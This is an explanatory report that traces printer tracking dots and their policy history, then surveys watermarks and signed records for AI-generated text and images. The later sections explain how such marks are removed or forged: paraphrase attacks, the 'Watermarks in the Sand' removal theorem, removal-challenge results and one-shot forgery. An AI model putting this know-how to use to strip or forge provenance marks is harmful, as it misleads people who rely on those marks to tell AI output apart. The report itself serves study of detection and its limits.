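EFF mainly objected that no law limited what anyone could do with the codes. The government could trace a political pamphlet without a court order or telling the person who printed it. According to EFF's *Is Your Printer Spying On You?* (2005), users' only protection was the manufacturer's privacy policy, if there was one. EFF also worried that an agency might obtain a manufacturer's whole customer database instead of asking about individual printers, or share the key to the code with other governments.

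EFF objected to what the system allowed, but did not point to any pamphlet that a government had traced using the dots. Secrecy made abuse hard to rule out, and publishers of political work could be traced. Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, checked its books and magazines and found dots in nearly all of them, including a visual essay on political resistance in Hong Kong.

Crean assured EFF that Xerox's security department considered each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. EFF called this somewhat comforting, if true. But Xerox could change this policy, and it didn't apply to other manufacturers.

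Crean's limit was also narrower than Pagano's. Pagano spoke of criminal acts in general, which would include leaking a classified document, but Crean's rule would have excluded such a leak. The Dutch ticket investigation and Europol's document requests suggest that police elsewhere also used the dots for more than tracing counterfeit money.

The best defence of the dots is that they give police a lead on a serious crime while barely affecting most people, whose pages nobody will ever examine. That defence would be more convincing with evidence of how often those leads worked. It also does not justify keeping buyers unaware of the dots. EFF did not tell people to avoid these printers, and it accepted that some would knowingly use them.

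In October 2004, Dutch members of parliament asked the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, to name the manufacturers involved, explain the secrecy and say how he was encouraging the companies to inform the public. The minister agreed that manufacturers should tell their customers but did not require them to, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005).

Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the practice was consistent with EU law. In *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, Frattini (2008), the commissioner for justice, replied that he knew of no specific national or EU law on tracking in printers and copiers. He said that the tracking information was not necessarily personal data, but that to the extent it could identify individuals, processing it might violate their rights to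 privacy and data protection.

Out-Law News' headline, *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law*, is fair, but much depends on Frattini's condition. A serial number may reveal nothing about a person until somebody matches it to a sales record. Police traced printers to make that connection, and the 2003 plan for Europol's database called for personal data on people and companies linked to the codes. His condition was therefore probably met in at least some European police work.

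Frattini did not announce an investigation or propose a new rule. EFF welcomed his answer and asked how hard the EU would press the United States to change its agreements with manufacturers. In asking this, EFF overlooked how much of the system was European. European central banks had been among the first to want tracing, and Europol was already handling requests of its own.

### After the dots became public

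Neither the United States nor the EU seems to have passed a law specifically on tracking dots. Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014) records that no law required manufacturers to track their customers, and none prevented them from stopping or offering an opt-out. Quartz also found no US requirement in 2017. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive that Frattini had cited, but it is also a general law with no special rule for printers.

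EFF said in 2017 that it had obtained documents describing a newer generation of tracking, which apparently works by slightly rearranging dots that the printer would print anyway. EFF's Seth Schoen told Quartz that the group had never decoded this version or found a way to detect it. Anzuoni tried the Dresden group's software on pages from two Xerox machines. It could not read the pages from either machine, although dots were visible under ultraviolet light on output from one of them.

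Manufacturers may have developed the newer codes because outsiders had read the old ones, but there is no direct evidence of that. Owners now know more about the practice in general, but find it harder to tell whether their own printers do it. In 2005, somebody with a blue light and a magnifying glass could often find out whether a printer marked its pages. With the newer codes, the same check might show nothing even if the printer can be traced.

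## What theory says about removing and forging watermarks

Like the newer printer codes, a watermark in AI-generated text is invisible to anyone without the right detector. No single word is enough to identify the watermark, so the detector counts how often the text uses words that a secret pattern favours, just as counting heads can reveal a biased coin.

### Counting matches

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to bias that choice. Before each pick, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change from one token to the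 next, so no word is always green. A company can hide the pattern by making the division also depend on a secret key.

Anyone who can reproduce the lists can count the green tokens in a text, without access to the model. If the two lists are the same size, a person who knows nothing about them will use a green token about half the time, as if flipping a coin for each one. In 200 tokens, that person should use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens is therefore

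(130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above chance. A fair coin comes up heads 130 or more times in 200 flips less than once in 50,000 tries.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4 standard deviations, or 129 green tokens in 200, which gives about 3 false positives in 100,000. Their marked texts averaged about 160 green tokens.

The calculation assumes that the coin flips are independent, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that uses the name 30 times gets 30 matches from one flip. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each such pair only once. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) cautions more generally that green-list methods do not seem able to guarantee both few false positives on every possible text and reliable detection of the model's unedited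 output. The figure of 3 in 100,000 is therefore an estimate for ordinary writing and could be wrong for unusual texts.

Green lists also change the model's word probabilities slightly. The watermarks now in commercial use mostly avoid this, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026). In these designs, the key supplies the random numbers for picking each token, and the detector checks whether the text fits those numbers unusually well. Averaged over all possible keys, the probabilities stay the same. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) says that Anthropic uses a version of one such method, SynthID-Text, for its Claude models. It also points out that leaving the probabilities unchanged does not make a watermark resistant to editing.

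### Short and predictable text

Longer texts are easier to identify because the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. If a share *p* of the tokens is green, a text of *T* tokens scores (2*p* − 1)√*T*. The table shows how long a text must be to reach a score of 4.

| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
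| 100% | 16 |
| 80% (about the average in the 2023 test) | 45 |
| 65% (130 in 200) | 178 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

At these lengths, a typical text just reaches the threshold, so about half of such texts would still fall short.

Predictable text has a lower share of green tokens because the model has less choice. After "The quick brown fox", almost any writer continues with "jumps over the lazy dog", whichever tokens are green. An early version of the green-list method banned red tokens completely, which could prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The later version leaves near-certain words unchanged, so they are green only by chance.

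Computer code has many tokens that leave the model little choice. Suppose the model has a real choice for only a quarter of the tokens in a text and picks green for 80% of those, while half of the rest are green. The overall green share is then 57.5%, and the detector needs more than 700 tokens instead of 45. In the 2023 test, the marked texts that the detector missed were typically copies or near copies of human writing that the model had memorised.

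A company can choose its false positive rate by setting the detector's threshold, but, as *BiMark* (2025) explains, the number of marked texts the detector misses also depends on how predictable the text is.

### Editing and false accusations

Light editing does not remove a strong watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens. Each change can affect at most two green tokens, the one changed and the next one, whose list depends on it. At least 600 green tokens remain, which is 6.3 standard deviations above chance. But a thorough rewrite changes far more than a fifth of the words.

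Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 checks a million human texts and 10,000 watermarked ones. The table compares its results when it finds 90% of the watermarked texts and when editing has cut that to 10%.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts flagged | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Human texts flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1.1% | 9.1% |
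| Marked texts missed | 1,000 | 9,000 |

When people edit AI text, the detector produces fewer correct flags but the same 100 false ones. Each flag is therefore less trustworthy, including those on other people's writing.

The company could lower the threshold to catch more of the edited texts. But if that raised the false positive rate to 1 in 100, the detector would flag 10,000 human-written texts, as many as there are marked texts in total. A teacher who checks hundreds of essays a year has good reason to insist on a very low false positive rate.

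### Robustness, unforgeability and public detection

A false positive rate applies only to people who write without knowing the pattern, not to someone who has studied marked texts and is trying to imitate them. Cryptographers therefore define each property by what an attacker may know and must not be able to do. The first two definitions below follow *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026), and the third follows *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025).

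- *Robustness*: no attacker with realistic computing power can produce content that is close to a marked output they have seen but that the detector misses.
- *Unforgeability*: no such attacker can produce content that is far from every marked output they have seen but that the detector flags.
- *Public detection*: the detector contains no secret, so the issuer can let anyone use it without limit and do no harm to the mark's security.

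"Close" needs a definition too, such as a maximum share of changed words.

Robustness and unforgeability conflict because a mark that survives editing will also be detected in texts the model never wrote. Somebody could add a "not" to a marked paragraph, or insert a person's name into an insulting sentence, and the detector would still attribute the result to the model. Treating every altered text as a forgery that the detector must reject would prevent this, but then the mark could not survive any editing. Lin and colleagues avoid the contradiction by counting a text as a forgery only if it is very different from what the model wrote, so their definition doesn't protect against small, malicious edits.

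Public detection makes watermarks easier to remove, because attackers can check whether each attempt worked. It also makes them easier to forge, because in most current designs it gives attackers the key they need.

### What a digital signature guarantees

The signed records described earlier provide both unforgeability and public detection because a digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who has the public key and a genuine signed message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a different message. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, an assumption cryptographers have tested thoroughly.

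The guarantee does not prevent someone from detaching the signature from the file. The file would then have no evidence of its origin, which is at least better than false evidence.

The public can also check a banknote without learning how to make one, for example by tilting it to see whether the hologram changes as it should. Publishing the key to an ordinary statistical watermark would let people check for the watermark, but it would also let them forge it. Banknote features are harder to detach than a signature because they are part of the note, but they are easier to forge, since a counterfeiter with good enough equipment can reproduce them, while no equipment upgrade helps someone forge a signature without the key.

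Copying also matters less for signatures than for banknotes, where even a perfect copy is counterfeit. Anyone can copy a signed photograph perfectly, signature included, but the signature is still correct because the photograph is the same.

### The argument that attackers can remove any strong watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly reducing the content's quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if two premises hold.

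The *quality premise* is that the attacker can tell whether a changed version answers the original request at least as well. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is no harder than writing it, so the attacker could even use the marked model to check.

The *random-change premise* is that the attacker can make random changes to an answer with a reasonable chance of preserving its quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other. The result must also stop depending on the original answer reasonably quickly.

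The attacker only has to preserve the text's quality, not its meaning. A student who wants to hide the use of AI, for example, just needs another essay that would get the same grade. If the attacker keeps making random changes and rejects any that lower the quality, the result eventually depends only on which good answers exist, not on the marked text. Because the secret key played no part in choosing the changes, the final text is as unrelated to the key as human text is, and the detector flags it no more often than it wrongly flags human text.

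A low false positive rate, which every useful detector needs, also lets the attack succeed. In the simplest version of the theorem, the attacker's chance of success is about half of (1 − false positive rate), or 45% when the false positive rate is 1 in 10. If the random-change premise also holds for lower-quality answers, the chance at that same rate can approach the maximum of 90%. The attacker does not need to know the key or which watermarking method the company used.

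Zhang and colleagues also use a thought experiment to show why greater model capability might favour the attacker. A user adds arbitrary conditions to a request until only one good answer satisfies them all. A model able to find that answer would have no other good answer to choose, and so no way to hide a watermark in its choice. Models in 2023 could not follow conditions that complicated.

### Where the premises fail

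The random-change premise fails for a request with only one correct answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. This doesn't help the defender, because watermarking also requires several good answers to choose from.

It may fail for stories too. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small changes without producing incoherent versions along the way. Other good stories may also have only bad ones between them. An attacker could still get from one good story to another by making larger changes or accepting a temporary drop in quality.

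To test how quickly random changes erase a text's connection to its original, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked language models which of two originals an altered text came from. Three models, each taking the cases that the previous one had failed, together identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, some after as many as 1,000 steps. The proof requires altered texts to become independent of their originals, and these had not. This result weakens the proof, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on a watermark, because a watermark can disappear long before every trace of the original does.

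The quality premise did poorly in the same study. The best automatic judge matched human opinions about 77% of the time, and its mistakes accumulated over many changes. On average the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% counting only the cases where people found the quality intact, though only ten volunteers did this check. The automatic judges were also models from around 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better ones could make the attack work. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 77% is probably out of date and the quality premise is likely closer to the truth now.

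For pictures and sound, the quality premise was the weaker one in 2023, because general-purpose models could judge quality only for text. Zhang and colleagues expected that to change. The random-change premise probably holds well for pictures, since one can usually change a small patch without spoiling the whole image.

The theorem is less relevant to an attacker who needs one particular piece of content. A student can accept a different essay, but someone faking evidence of a meeting needs to show specific people in a specific room. The attacker can include those details in the definition of quality, but then fewer versions are acceptable and it may be harder to get from one to another. Anyone who already has an equally good model without a watermark can use that instead.

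Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. Their theorem does not cover forgery.

### An image watermark that anyone could check

Fairoze and colleagues asked whether an image watermark could be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once. They counted a watermark as robust if it survived ordinary handling, and did not consider deliberate removal.

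The design signs a compact description of the picture, like those used in fingerprint matching, which should stay nearly the same after resizing or recompression. A signature on the pixels themselves would no longer match once it was hidden in the picture, because adding the watermark changes the pixels. The issuer hides the description and its signature in the picture as a watermark. Anyone can then check the picture by extracting both, verifying the signature with the public key, and comparing the signed description with a new one made from the picture.

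Fairoze and colleagues prove that the design has all three properties if its parts are good enough. Secure signatures already exist, but there is not yet a description method that prevents attackers from making two different pictures match. When nobody interfered, the best existing models scored about 0.99 at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Small deliberate changes to the pictures cut one leading model's score from 0.986 to 0.057, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

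In 2021, soon after Apple put a picture-matching model on its devices to detect known images of child sexual abuse, attacks appeared that produced false matches. Collomosse and Parsons's plan to catch copied watermarks by comparing each picture with a stored fingerprint has the same weakness. The comparison should still stop a careless copier, but perhaps not a skilled forger who has the matching model.

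The watermark's limited capacity is a smaller obstacle. Common signatures with standard security take at least 384 to 512 bits, while TrustMark, a recent image watermark, holds at most about 200 bits. Fairoze and colleagues expect capacity to grow. An issuer could also keep the signature and description in an online database and put only a reference in the picture, but then nobody could check the picture while the database was offline.

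### Unforgeable watermarks for text

Lin and colleagues found a way around the matching problem for text. They use a *property-preserving hash*, a short code that lets a checker tell whether another text is close to the original, and that attackers cannot feasibly trick. Signing this code produces a *robust signature*, which is valid for the original and for near copies but not for anything else. The watermark then works as follows:

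1. The model writes a block of text in the normal way.
2. The software computes the block's code and signs it.
3. The model writes the next block with that signature hidden in its choice of words, and the process repeats.
4. A checker recovers the signature from each block and tests it against the block before.

Lin and colleagues prove that, even when the checking key is public, nobody can forge a text far from everything the model had written as long as it is infeasible to forge an ordinary signature or defeat the hash. One version of their scheme can also recover the model's original wording from a near copy, so if somebody has replaced a word to change the meaning, a checker could see the original word.

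The robustness is much more limited, because a text counts as "close" only if somebody has replaced a few words without moving the others. Inserting or deleting a word shifts the rest of its block out of line, and a paraphrase would do this throughout the text. The text must also be fairly unpredictable and long enough for at least two blocks. In the public version, the mark tolerates a smaller share of changes as the blocks get longer. The proof doesn't cover the last block of a passage, so a forger might be able to replace the ending.

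Lin and colleagues suggest that a similar hash could, in principle, fix the image design. But available hashes compare pixel values, so they could treat a slightly shifted picture as a different one, and they may be too slow or bulky to use.

These constructions are consistent with the impossibility theorem because they are guaranteed to survive only limited changes, which makes them weak watermarks in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The table compares each proof's assumptions with real conditions.

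| Result | What the proof assumes | How well it matches real use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a digital signature without the key | Certain mathematical problems are hard | Well, as long as owners protect their keys |
| Attackers can remove any strong watermark (Zhang and colleagues) | They can judge quality, and random changes can reach any good answer | Partly, and probably better as models improve |
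| An image watermark can have all three properties (Fairoze and colleagues) | Nobody can trick the picture matching | Poorly, because existing models are easy to trick |
| A text watermark can have all three properties (Lin and colleagues) | Standard cryptography is secure, and the text is unpredictable | Poorly for robustness, because people rarely edit only by replacing words |

Theoretical results are therefore more encouraging about preventing forgery than about preventing removal. Preventing forgery matters more for banknotes than for AI marks, since a person passing off AI output as human work usually wants to remove the mark.

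### Publishing half of the key

In October 2026, Milis and colleagues still knew of no cryptographic text watermark that was robust, fast and publicly checkable. They proposed a compromise that they do not claim is unforgeable. For each token, the model uses one of two keys, chosen at random. The company publishes one key in a detector that anyone can use and keeps the other secret.

In an untouched text, the two keys should give similar scores. A person who uses the public detector to strip or add the signal mostly changes the public score, so the company can check for a gap between the two scores. This extra test adds false positives. At the study's settings, the two tests together would wrongly label about 2 in 1,000 unmarked texts, so a company would probably want stricter settings.

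In experiments, forgery hardly ever worked when the public detector gave only a yes or no. Scores for each word made it much easier, and a single overall score was about as revealing. Even with the split key, careful attackers who could see the scores got up to 45% of their forgeries past both tests. A public detector added less to the risk of removal, because simply rephrasing the text often removed the watermark without one.

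The results support offering a public detector that answers only yes or no and limits how often each person can use it. Central banks likewise publish some of the ways to check a banknote and keep others secret.

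## Laboratory tests of AI watermarks and signed records

Real watermarks only partly meet the assumptions in the proofs, so researchers still have to test how well each one holds up. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account from a company running a watermark at scale. It describes the Google DeepMind system, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

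### What Google wanted from its watermark

SynthID-Image adds its watermark after a model has finished the picture. One neural network changes the pixels slightly, and another looks for those changes. Google chose this approach so that a single watermark could cover all its image models, including future ones.

The watermark had to be invisible, survive everyday changes, carry a payload, resist attackers and add little delay. These aims conflict because a stronger signal is easier to detect and can hold more bits, but is also easier to see. Speed matters most for the detector because Google expects platforms and search engines to check pictures far more often than models generate them.

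Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove the watermark or forge it on somebody else's picture. An attacker's chances depend on their computing power and access. Somebody who can only submit pictures to the detector is in a much weaker position than somebody with a copy of it. Having the same picture with and without the watermark also helps an attacker a lot. Partners who license the system can produce such pairs, so licensing it is riskier than using it in-house.

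Google aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out on a large scale, and does not expect perfect security. It can update the detector when a new attack appears, but it cannot change the watermarks in pictures it has already released. It therefore gives priority to weaknesses that it can fix only when marking a picture.

### Ordinary handling

Google tested SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. The researchers applied 30 everyday changes, including compression, rotation, colour filters and added text, first at random strengths and then at the strongest setting. They set each detector to give about one false positive per 1,000 unmarked pictures. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each detector still found.

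| System | Payload (bits) | All changes, random strength | All changes, strongest setting | Spatial changes only, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 32 | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 89% | 77% | 52% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 79% | 69% | 26% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72% | 67% | 16% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Every system except StegaStamp did worst when several changes to a picture were combined at full strength. Detection then fell to 98% for SynthID-O, 56% for WAM and about 7% for InvisMark. StegaStamp did worst on spatial changes, such as rotating or flipping the picture.

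These figures probably make SynthID look somewhat better than it is, because Google chose and tuned the 30 changes and trained its own system to withstand a wide range of changes. The lead is still too large to dismiss. Google also asked people to look for visible flaws and collected 10,000 ratings for each system. SynthID-O's watermark added the fewest flaws, and StegaStamp's added the most.

### Payload, visibility and robustness

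Microsoft's InvisMark addressed this trade-off a year earlier. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that image watermarks then typically carried fewer than 100 bits. The method uses the extra room for hidden signal in the large images made by newer AI models. With a 100-bit watermark, its detector read at least 97% of the bits correctly after each of 14 kinds of change to the image. StegaStamp did slightly better after compression, but its average squared change to the pixels was about 25 times as large.

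A decoder can read 97% of the bits correctly and still get the message wrong. If each of 100 bits had a 97.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right would be about 8% (0.975¹⁰⁰). Xu and colleagues therefore also built a 256-bit version, which has room for an identifier and error correction.

InvisMark did much worse in Google's test than in Microsoft's. The tests measured different things, but part of the gap probably also comes from differences in how they altered the pictures. Microsoft rotated pictures by at most 10 degrees and kept at least three-quarters of each one when cropping. A designer's own results are therefore best read as a measure of how well a watermark survives the changes its designer expected.

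Meta's Pixel Seal is one of the strongest newer systems that anyone can download. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares it with InvisMark on 1,000 AI-generated images. After spatial changes, the Pixel Seal detector read 95% of its 256 bits, while the InvisMark detector read 77% of a much shorter message. InvisMark's watermark was slightly less visible. Its detector also read a slightly higher share of bits, 94% against 91%, when the researchers combined cropping, compression and a brightness change.

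Meta also trained versions of Pixel Seal with different priorities, which shows the trade-off within a single design. In the table below, a visibility score of 1 means that three-quarters of viewers would notice a difference from the original.

| Training priority | Bits read correctly after combined changes | Visibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 96% | 0.56 |
| Balance | 94% | 0.44 |
| Invisibility | 86% | 0.30 |

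Watermarks are harder to read in video. After cropping, a brightness change and video compression, the detector read only about 70% of Pixel Seal's bits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For a 256-bit message, 70% is about 179 correct bits, which guessing would reach less than once in a billion tries. The detector can therefore detect the watermark in a typical clip, but it cannot read the message without heavy error correction.

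Pixel Seal's watermark also remained readable in a test outside Meta. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) embedded it in 500 AI-generated images, then cropped them slightly, compressed them or simulated a screenshot. They could still read at least 90% of the watermark's bits in every image.

People now also edit pictures by asking an AI program to swap an object or change the style, which can redraw much of the picture. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks against five such editors, using edits that were not meant to defeat the watermarks. Tree-Ring, a design from 2023, survived in 63% to 80% of pictures, depending on the editor. The other seven survived in at least 98% of pictures at the main settings.

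The designs differed more after the edited pictures were also compressed, blurred or otherwise altered. Detection then averaged 36% to 47% for Tree-Ring and 80% to 93% for a design called PRC, but stayed above 99% for the four best. Editing the same picture five times in a row cut Tree-Ring's detection rate from 98% to 6%, while five of the designs stayed at 100%. Ordinary AI editing is therefore a serious problem for some watermarks but not for watermarks in general.

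Watermarks designed to have no effect on picture quality may be less robust. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* reports that its image watermark was detectable in just under half of pictures after spatial changes, even with a threshold loose enough to flag about one in five unmarked pictures.

### False positives in practice

A detector that finds watermarks after heavy editing is useful only if it rarely reports them in unmarked pictures. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni tested openly available systems in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) and judged that Pixel Seal offered the best balance for images and video, and AudioSeal for sound. In their tests, the TrustMark family's built-in detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images.

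The researchers recommend checking for one expected message instead of accepting any message that looks valid. This works well when a company is looking for its own mark, but a browser that reads an unknown identifier from a picture has nothing to compare it with until it looks the identifier up.

A detector must be tested on many pictures to show that its false positive rate is low. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that it would need to produce no false positives on 3,688 independent files to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. They had 85 images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) likewise found no false positives from OpenAI's SynthID checker, but if the test covered 200 real pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

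Tests on text have the same difficulty. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) used a threshold that should give 1% false positives, and measured 2.0% for one text watermark and 0.3% for another. With 300 samples each, those rates amount to six false positives and one, so both differences from 1% could be due to chance.

### Deliberate removal

The largest public test of watermark removal was a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. It drew 298 teams and 2,722 submissions, according to *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* by Ding, An and colleagues. Teams in one track knew which watermarking method the organisers had used but not its settings, while teams in the other knew nothing about the method.

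*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) reports that the contest had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. The organisers scored both watermark removal and picture quality, using detectors set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 unmarked images, and people checked the final rankings. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images while keeping visual quality high.

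The best teams did not need to know the method, so keeping it secret would have given little protection against them. They could check their scores up to five times a day in each track, which a real attacker might not be able to do. The 89% is an average for the winners only. It shows what skilled and motivated people could do to the watermarks of 2024, which did not include today's strongest designs.

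There is less evidence on commercial systems. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test on only 20 images with Google's deployed SynthID watermark, in which a basic attack failed but more advanced ones succeeded.

A watermark that survives ordinary editing may not survive deliberate removal. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns against treating compression, AI editing and complete regeneration of a picture as tests of the same property. For example, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Made to Measure* that the VINE watermark withstood regeneration better than spatial changes, while TrustMark did the opposite.

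Li and colleagues combined up to three watermarks in one picture. They wrote 7,321 sets of requirements, each listing the attacks the watermarks had to survive, the allowed false positive rate, the minimum picture quality and the maximum processing time. The attacker had the marked picture but neither the key nor the original.

| Approach | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| The best-suited single watermark, at its best strength | 73% |
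| All three watermarks every time | 94% |
| A combination chosen for each set of requirements | 96% |

Combining watermarks clearly helps against known attacks, but it has drawbacks. Each added watermark changes the pixels further and takes time to read. Each extra reading also gives the detector another chance of a false positive. If ten readings share a limit of one false positive per million pictures, the limit for each reading is only one in ten million. The detector must then require a closer match, which makes damaged watermarks easier to miss. An attack that is not on the list could still defeat all three.

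### Forgery

Some watermarks are easy to forge even though they survive editing well. If the hidden pattern is much the same in every picture, a forger may be able to copy it onto an unrelated one. *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking* (2026) measured this risk in five systems and found that it differed greatly, even between systems with similar training. Buyers therefore can't assume that a watermark that survives cropping and compression will also resist forgery.

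A single marked picture can be enough to forge or remove a watermark. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) tested several designs that add the watermark while generating the picture. With one leaked example, known attacks made the detector classify unmarked pictures as marked almost every time, and could nearly destroy the watermark in marked pictures. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports forging watermarks from a single marked picture for several designs that add the watermark after the picture is made.

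Access to one example is a very low bar, since anybody can generate a picture with a public AI service.

The most promising defence is to make the watermark depend on the picture, so that it no longer matches if someone moves it to another picture. Google says it trains SynthID-Image this way. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested the idea on an existing watermark called Gaussian Shading. The change cut the share of correct bits in forged pictures from 99.7% to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

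*PP-Mark* (2026) reports similarly strong results for a watermark that anyone can check. The forger had one marked picture, did not know the design and tried to transfer the mark to 100 others. Forgery succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases, about as often as the detector would flag an unmarked picture. InvisMark, TrustMark and several other systems were forged more often. With only 100 pictures, the test cannot rule out a true success rate of a few percent, and a forger who had studied PP-Mark might succeed more often.

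These defences resisted older attacks in tests run by their own designers, but forgers have not yet had much chance to respond. Forging a digital signature is much harder than forging a watermark, but a valid signature can still accompany a misleading record.

### When a signed record and a watermark disagree

In a March 2026 study, Nemecek and colleagues attached two kinds of signed record to the same 500 watermarked AI images. One kind identified the image as AI-generated, and the other listed only an ordinary edit. Both had valid signatures, and nobody had to break any cryptography, because the C2PA standard does not require signers to declare that an image came from AI.

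The researchers then submitted one of the images to the public Content Credentials website. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but presented it as edited by a person when it carried the misleading one. Because the researchers had used their own certificate, the site warned that it did not recognise the signer. A record from a recognised signer would not have triggered this warning. The site did not check for the watermark in either case.

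The website correctly found that nobody had altered the record, and a watermark detector would have correctly found the AI mark. The failure was that nothing compared the two results, so a person who saw only the website would have been misled despite the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check. The table shows the possible results and what a cautious reader could conclude from each.

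| Signed record | AI watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | The origin is unknown |
| None | Found | Probably AI-generated, with no further history |
| Valid, declares AI | Found | AI-generated, and the two layers agree |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The layers contradict each other, so somebody should investigate |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Not found | It may be a photograph, or AI output with no surviving mark |

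The joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. They included 2,000 with contradictory layers, 1,500 of which the researchers had cropped, compressed or put through a simulated screenshot. The conditions favored a perfect score, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the watermark, and Pixel Seal survived every change they made. The test does show that the two answers are easy to compare once both are available.

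The last row of the table is the weak point, because an attacker who removes the watermark and attaches a misleading record leaves no contradiction between the layers. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a contradiction.

A contradiction also does not show which layer is wrong. They call a picture in the fourth row an "authenticated fake", which was correct in their experiment. Elsewhere, the same contradiction could come from a real photograph with a forged AI watermark, or from an innocent mistake, since an editing program doesn't have to check for a watermark before it signs a record of someone's edits.

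Banknote machines avoid this problem by checking several features together, so one wrong feature can be enough to reject a note. Separate tools for AI content from two companies provide that kind of check only if someone connects them and decides what to do when their results conflict.

A second layer can also help when the first fails. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks and fingerprint matching on the same altered copies and found that the two methods often failed on different copies. Together, they identified 69% of the image copies, which is useful for recovering lost records but leaves almost a third unidentified.

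The layers also sometimes interfere with each other. In the same study, adding a watermark changed one common type of fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals. Fingerprint matching can also produce false positives. If the chance of a false match is one in ten million for each stored picture, about one in ten searches through a million pictures will produce a false match.

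### Casual users and experts

The National Research Council's classes of counterfeiter help interpret these results. Most people who strip an AI mark are probably not counterfeiters, since a screenshot or an upload can remove a signed record by accident. The table gives a rough comparison, assuming a current watermark that has tested well against ordinary handling.

| Who handles the picture | Signed record | Watermark |
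|---|---|---|
| Somebody sharing it normally | Often lost by accident | Nearly always survives |
| An *opportunist* who tries cropping or a screenshot | Easy to remove | Usually survives |
| A *petty criminal* with ready-made software | Easy to remove | Depends on the design and the software |
| A *professional* with time and expertise | Easy to remove, but very hard to forge without the key | Probably removable, and sometimes forgeable |
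| Somebody with their own capable AI model | Need not add one | Need not add one |

Using both therefore makes sense, because a watermark stops more casual removal than a signed record does, and a signed record protects better against expert forgery. Neither does much to stop the person in the last row, who resembles a state-sponsored counterfeiter with a government's own printing equipment, except that capable AI models are much easier to obtain than such equipment.

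An expert who writes software to remove a watermark can give it to amateurs, who can use it without any expertise, much as home printers let amateurs copy banknotes. The competition result is therefore a warning about what less skilled people may be able to do later.

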